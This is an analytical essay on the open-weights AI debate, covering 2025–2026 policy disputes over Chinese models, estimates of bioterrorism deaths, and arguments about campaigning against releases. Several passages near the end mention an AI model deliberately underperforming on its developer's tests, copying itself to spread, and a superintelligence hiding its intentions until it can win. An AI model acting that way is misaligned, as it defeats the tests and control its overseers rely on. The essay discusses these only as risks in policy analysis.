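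The argument resumed in spring 2025, after Ngo published a talk on the EA Forum describing two fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which anyone can do terrible damage, and want central control. Others fear that a few people will control AI and through it everyone else, and they want power spread widely. Many defenders of open weights belong to the second group. One commenter thought the AI safety community's failure to appreciate their concern had caused "a completely unnecessary polarisation", and offered Jeremy Howard as an example.

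Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had written the best-known reply to the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation". The paper proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, and discussed licensing their developers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire and concentrate power, and that they might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

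Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's lead authors, denied that he and his colleagues had ignored any of this. He said the paper acknowledged each of Howard's main points, and that several of his colleagues and he had published earlier work on the danger of AI concentrating power. O'Keefe thought Howard simply found it outrageous that anyone should need permission to build or publish a model. In a joint webinar, they had asked Howard whether he would still favour openness if an AI system turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought that belief was reasonable but didn't answer the question, because Howard hadn't said what to do if it was wrong.

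O'Keefe did not think gentler wording would have helped. To keep Howard's support, the authors would have had to hide what they believed and fill the paper with hedges. People being angry with you, he wrote, "is the price of trying to influence policy". He preferred researchers to make their full case politely, hear the objections, and then revise. He agreed that the paper should have said more about centralisation, and thought Howard's essay had improved the debate.

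The other commenter agreed that some open-source advocates would have been angry whatever the paper said, but argued that it was not settled in advance how angry they would get, how many would join them, or which other allies the movement could have won. Concentration of power was the central issue for Howard, so an acknowledgement on page 31 was never going to satisfy him. After listening again to parts of the webinar, the commenter found Howard much more persuasive than in 2023. The commenter also refused to blame the failure of SB 1047 entirely on e/acc and hostile investors.

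O'Keefe seems to be right about Howard, whose essay attacks licensing itself. The case also counts against Ngo's 2023 advice, because the paper was about frontier models in general and still drew objections from defenders of open source. But Howard already had firm views, and the commenter was also concerned about people who didn't. One such person wrote on LessWrong that they had liked AI safety when it meant working on alignment and interpretability, but were put off once it came to mean opposing open source, competition and progress. Polite wording might not have kept that person's support either, because they objected to the policies, but different policies might have.

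### The 2026 fight over Chinese models

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 moved the dispute to Washington. Axios reported on 20 July that officials were again looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of the story, says they were considering procurement limits and security warnings. A Chinese summary, 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), adds that the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, until officials wary of stifling innovation stopped them. It also cites a source close to the government, who said that every three to five months a leading AI lab or its allies proposed banning open models.

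Ngo had feared a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. The officials who stopped the 2025 rules fit that description, but others in the administration wanted to restrict open models because of China.

The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter had 77 signatories at first, by PPC Land's count, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and Goodfire, an interpretability research company. Google and OpenAI joined a little later.

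Mowshowitz's prediction looks better here than Ngo's. Three years of mostly harmless releases had not made open source's defenders more willing to accept limits, and most of the industry now sided with them. But Ngo had expected the defenders to change their minds after clear misuse, and no open model had yet caused a disaster that would test his prediction. The worst incident that month, the attack on Hugging Face, involved a closed model. There were also small signs of the change he expected, such as Lambert's second thoughts about cybersecurity in October.

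Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, so "punching down" no longer describes the situation. Ngo wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier, but Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 about six months behind. Takeoff would now have to be considerably faster than Ngo needed to assume in 2023 for open models to be irrelevant. The condition for his disclosure period has arguably been met.

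Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement on 27 July denying that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights. Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders, because he thought that in biology an attacker might work quickly while the defence took years.

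Amodei's proposal for testing is close to what Ngo recommended in 2023, a rule based on capability that does not single out open source. Amodei thought it was close to a consensus, which supports Ngo's view that such rules are easier to pass. But it did not prevent hostility toward Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Akash and O'Keefe would have expected this. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its critics could point to a commercial motive, which they could not have done with Elmore or Mowshowitz.

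Pressure for restrictions returned in November. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, described a plan to require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing. On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on the same subject (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with the help of Chinese models.

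Mowshowitz had expected a crisis to create an opening for restrictions, and Kimi K3 created one without harming anybody. But the House chairs want American companies to produce more open-weight models, and they did not use the opening to oppose such models.

None of this shows what good or harm the safety campaigns did. The companies that signed the letter had their own reasons, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and many of the other signatories save money by using those models. The officials and the House chairs were worried about China. All of them might have acted the same way even if nobody on either forum had criticised an open release.

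## Whether to campaign now, later or never

Ngo and Mowshowitz argued mostly about politics. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, began with an estimate of how many people open models might kill. In May 2025 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model might significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company was mainly worried about biological weapons.

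In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) thought that other companies probably had models past the danger threshold or soon would. Several publicly available models already outscored expert virologists on the best public test, and he put the chance that one of them, OpenAI's o3, was past the threshold at perhaps 35%. He then asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of such a model, and whether people worried about AI should campaign to prevent it.

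### The expected deaths

Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models had the ability and their safeguards worked well. The figure is an average over possible outcomes. In most years few people or none would die, but very occasionally an attack would start a pandemic that killed millions.

Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people, and guessed that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year, which is less than his total of 100,000. To reach that total, the chance has to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic has to kill about 100 million people. Greenblatt did not explain the difference, but he noted that pandemic deaths are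 heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. He also feared that a well-publicised early attack would inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States.

Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed to a contest run by the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which people invented plenty of cheap and very destructive terrorist plots that real terrorists don't seem to try. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but said a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his.

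A reader on the EA Forum compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 with the toll of past epidemics, which the reader calculated had killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That rate would be about 2.4 million people a year now, and Greenblatt's figure would add about 4%.

Greenblatt also valued each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the yearly cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output beyond what the same model would add behind an API. He doubted that they would, and he would have judged the releases harmful if nothing else had been at stake.

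### The benefit without a number

Greenblatt worried more about later systems that can do all human intellectual work. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. He thought open weights reduce this danger in two ways. They help outside safety researchers, as Critch had argued, partly by letting them use a model without its refusals. They also show the public and governments what AI can do, which he thought might also make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI.

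He thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, but did not estimate their size, because that would mean putting a value on extra safety research and public awareness. His other figures help to explain why he did without an estimate. Twenty per cent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open releases lowered that expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused, while an increase of the same size would double the harm. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open models make a takeover less likely at all, and he gave little evidence for his judgement that they do.

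According to Greenblatt, one way open models might make a takeover more likely is by helping outside researchers build more capable AI. He also suggested, more speculatively, that they might slow AI down by reducing the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment. Lambert also argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) that strong open models leave closed labs with less money to invest in the next generation.

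Several commenters on LessWrong questioned how much open weights help safety research. One had looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found very little. Researchers mostly used small models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is typical, companies could publish small models and withhold the largest, and researchers would lose little. The commenter added that developers lose less by removing biology from a small model's training data, since customers who care about biology will choose a large model anyway. Someone replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would move to larger models in time, but also thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter to safety research.

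The argument has a serious problem, because most of the danger comes from the most capable open model, while researchers may get most of the benefit from far less capable ones. The problem has become worse as models have grown, since few university groups can run one as large as Kimi K3.

Another commenter thought that open models might increase the risk of extinction by giving more groups abilities close to the frontier. North Korea, for example, probably can't train a frontier model, but it might be able to further train a published one for dangerous purposes, including weapons work. The same commenter thought that COVID-19 had made societies worse at reasoning, and wondered how a wave of bioterrorism would affect their decisions about AI at a critical time. Greenblatt had counted the deaths from a pandemic as a harm and the greater awareness as a benefit, but if the commenter is right,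 the pandemic would also make people less able to act on what they had learned.

Greenblatt named two changes that would weaken his case. Open models would add much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed ones. He also would not think the deaths worth accepting if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks competently.

### What to say to companies

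Greenblatt did not conclude that anyone should promote these releases, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thought a company that released a model with a reasonable chance of being past the line would be acting aggressively and on its own authority, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

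He also advised people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against the releases, because the releases were probably beneficial from their point of view and open models are popular enough that a fight over them would have large downsides. By campaigning he meant writing opinion pieces, organising lab employees, lobbying policymakers and running social media campaigns. Saying that a release is bad did not count, and he was sympathetic to people who called such releases unacceptably dangerous. Yet his list of things people should not "say or advocate for" included saying that a particular release had been very harmful because it helped amateurs make weapons. It is hard to see how a writer with a large audience could follow both pieces of advice.

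Greenblatt still wanted people to press companies to keep their safety commitments, test their models properly and tell the truth about the dangers. He thought a company could weaken a commitment if it made a clear public case that discussed the real disadvantages, though he didn't expect companies to do so. This position creates an odd incentive, because companies that promise more face more pressure. Campaigners may criticise a company that promised to withhold dangerous weights and then published them, but Greenblatt did not want them to ask a company still writing its policy to make that promise.

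He also wanted companies that publish weights to leave dangerous virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third. An EA Forum explainer for policy people, *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, describes the experimental evidence. Researchers on a project called Deep Ignorance removed material about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored close to chance on questions about such threats, and stayed well below unfiltered models even after training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the removed material. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences tested held up when attackers combined this with retraining.

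The explainer argues that people working on biosecurity should give open models at least as much attention as Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models. It calls for more funding for this kind of research and serious discussion of when developers should publish weights, but it does not call for a campaign against releases.

### When his view would change

Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful overall once models can either speed up AI research substantially (perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast) or copy themselves and survive on their own. He was less sure about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought releasing them would probably be bad too. He also opposed any release that revealed important training advances competitors did not already know.

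Even then, Greenblatt was unsure that campaigning would be worthwhile, because he guessed that large companies and governments would no longer want to publish such models. That would require companies to know what their models can do. One commenter thought an open release was most likely to lead to extinction if a model deliberately underperformed in its developer's tests, the developer published it, and it then spread by copying itself. Greenblatt acknowledged that a company might underestimate a model. In *Some thoughts on open-source AI* (2024), Ngo doubted that rogue open models would gain much power by spreading across the internet. He worried more about AI systems already working inside influential institutions.

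Some people favour campaigning early even if today's models do little harm, because an early win would set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. Mowshowitz had similarly wanted to lay the groundwork before a crisis. Greenblatt was not persuaded, because campaigners would be getting into a large fight over a demand they only half believed in, for a win that might not matter much. His objection is strongest against people who share his estimate. Mowshowitz believed in the demand, so he would not have been misrepresenting his views to set a precedent.

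A commenter suggested an easier way to prepare: some people could say in advance that the releases are a terrible idea, so that others will trust them if things go wrong. This needs no lobbying, and Greenblatt's definition of advocacy allows it. The risk, as Ngo had warned Elmore, is that people who give early warnings look like alarmists if nothing happens for years. Such a wait is likely on Greenblatt's numbers, because if the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.33%, there is a 99% chance that three years will pass without one.

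Another comment gives some idea of how campaigning could hurt advocates politically. Replying to a post that advised people not to campaign against open models, a reader from a technical field outside AI dismissed much AI safety work as "self-serving nonsense" and said it was convenient that the leading companies and their shareholding employees agreed that open models meant doom.

### Alexander's case for waiting

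Scott Alexander gave similar advice in August 2026, after Microsoft published the July open letter. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he noted that some supporters of open models suspected AI safety groups of leading the opposition. He knew of none that had made opposing open models its main cause, and most had stayed quietly neutral.

He thinks governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but eager to react to them, often too strongly, and gives the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the hacking of Hugging Face as examples. Because acting in advance uses up a lot of political capital, he argues that a movement should do it only when acting after the first incident would be too late.

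Alexander thinks that an AI takeover meets this test, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and researchers may need years to learn how to prevent that. He thinks hacking does not meet it, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, he is confident that governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

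He finds bioterrorism a harder case but reaches the same conclusion. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorist attacks is zero, and the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread widely. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he thinks governments would panic and ban open models.

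Alexander concedes that this may fail, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody might attempt an attack between the two stages. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention in any case.

The median of zero is weak evidence against Greenblatt's view, because most of the expected deaths in his estimate come from rare pandemics, and he too would expect nearly every attack on the list to fail. Alexander thinks a small early attack would lead to a ban, while Greenblatt thinks it might lead to more attacks by imitators, who would already have copies of the model.

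Other LessWrong writers have a similar disagreement about warning shots. One expects bad actors to misuse open models early enough to provide a warning, and expects the American government to stop the releases before they threaten human survival. Another fears that civilisation might not recover from the first really bad incident, and would rather persuade decision-makers with demonstrations of the danger, which might have the same effect as a warning shot without harming anyone.

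Alexander gave two further reasons for leaving open models alone. He thought their supporters were so strong and so convinced that fighting them would use up all the movement's political capital "and still fail". He also saw value in what they wanted, since open weights are the only way a person can truly own an AI. He thought they deserved a chance to show that it can be safe. He would support a good policy that happened to hurt open models, as long as its backers admitted this.

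### How far behind open models are

Alexander is less worried about a takeover by an open model, because closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years and he expects this to continue. If the closed models are under control, people will have six months to see the danger and use those models to prepare. Other estimates of the gap differ.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. The institute had fewer of these simulations and treated their results as weaker evidence.

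Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based the claim in its title on Kimi K3's high place in user-preference rankings. Mowshowitz rejected that claim, and Lambert thought the gap had shrunk but not closed.

| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, citing the US government's testing centre | DeepSeek's newest model, April 2026 | about 8 |
| AISI | hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
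| AISI | hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* | Kimi K3 overall | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Greenblatt, quoted in *On Kimi K3* | Kimi K3, mainly its initial training | about 8 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | the gap after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5, down from 6 to 9 |

Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, but the gap has not been as steady as Alexander suggests. Both AISI and Lambert found that it had narrowed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in October were too mixed to show whether it has narrowed further. The gap could widen again. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Kimi K3* thought an open model as large as Mythos would probably need servers that link more chips together, or newer memory.

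Even if the gap stayed the same in months, it could give less warning over time. Mowshowitz remarked that the months "are denser now" because AI improves more in each one. Ngo had wanted a gap of a year or two. Lambert called even nine months very short, although he saw the delay as the world's natural buffer and wanted to keep it.

### What a ban could still do

Alexander expects governments to ban open-weight AI after the first serious incident. Criminals and terrorists could keep their copies of the model that caused it, but a ban could stop companies from hosting that model and developers from publishing a more dangerous one. His argument depends only on stopping the more dangerous release, but it works only if the first incident comes well before anyone publishes a model capable of a catastrophe. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October, so if a government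 took a year to pass a law, several newer models might already be out.

Members of Congress responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack, as Alexander's view of politics would predict, but their bill left out open-weight models. An incident involving an open model might lead to a different law. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, also expects governments to react strongly. In a post reproduced in *On Kimi K3*, he predicted that once they recognise the risks, they will tolerate much less danger than he would.

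A ban would also have to reach China, whose companies publish the strongest open models. Lambert reported in Interconnects that Xi Jinping had committed the country to open-source AI in a speech the same week that Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Mowshowitz still expects the Chinese government to clamp down hard when it feels it must, as it did during the pandemic. If he is right, Alexander's pattern may hold in both countries, but neither government can be sure the other will act in time. Lambert doubts bans can keep open models from bad actors. He thinks heavy regulation would only delay the inevitable and might lead people to think they no longer need to prepare.

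Campaigners can also act before an incident without seeking a ban. The EA Forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours giving defenders access to a new model first, and warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could centralise power. For biology, Greenblatt recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders and customers much more carefully. Screening would still help after a release, since many would-be attackers with a copy of the model would need to buy DNA. He thought it could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that can help develop new weapons. Campaigners could ask for stricter screening now without fighting the supporters of open weights.
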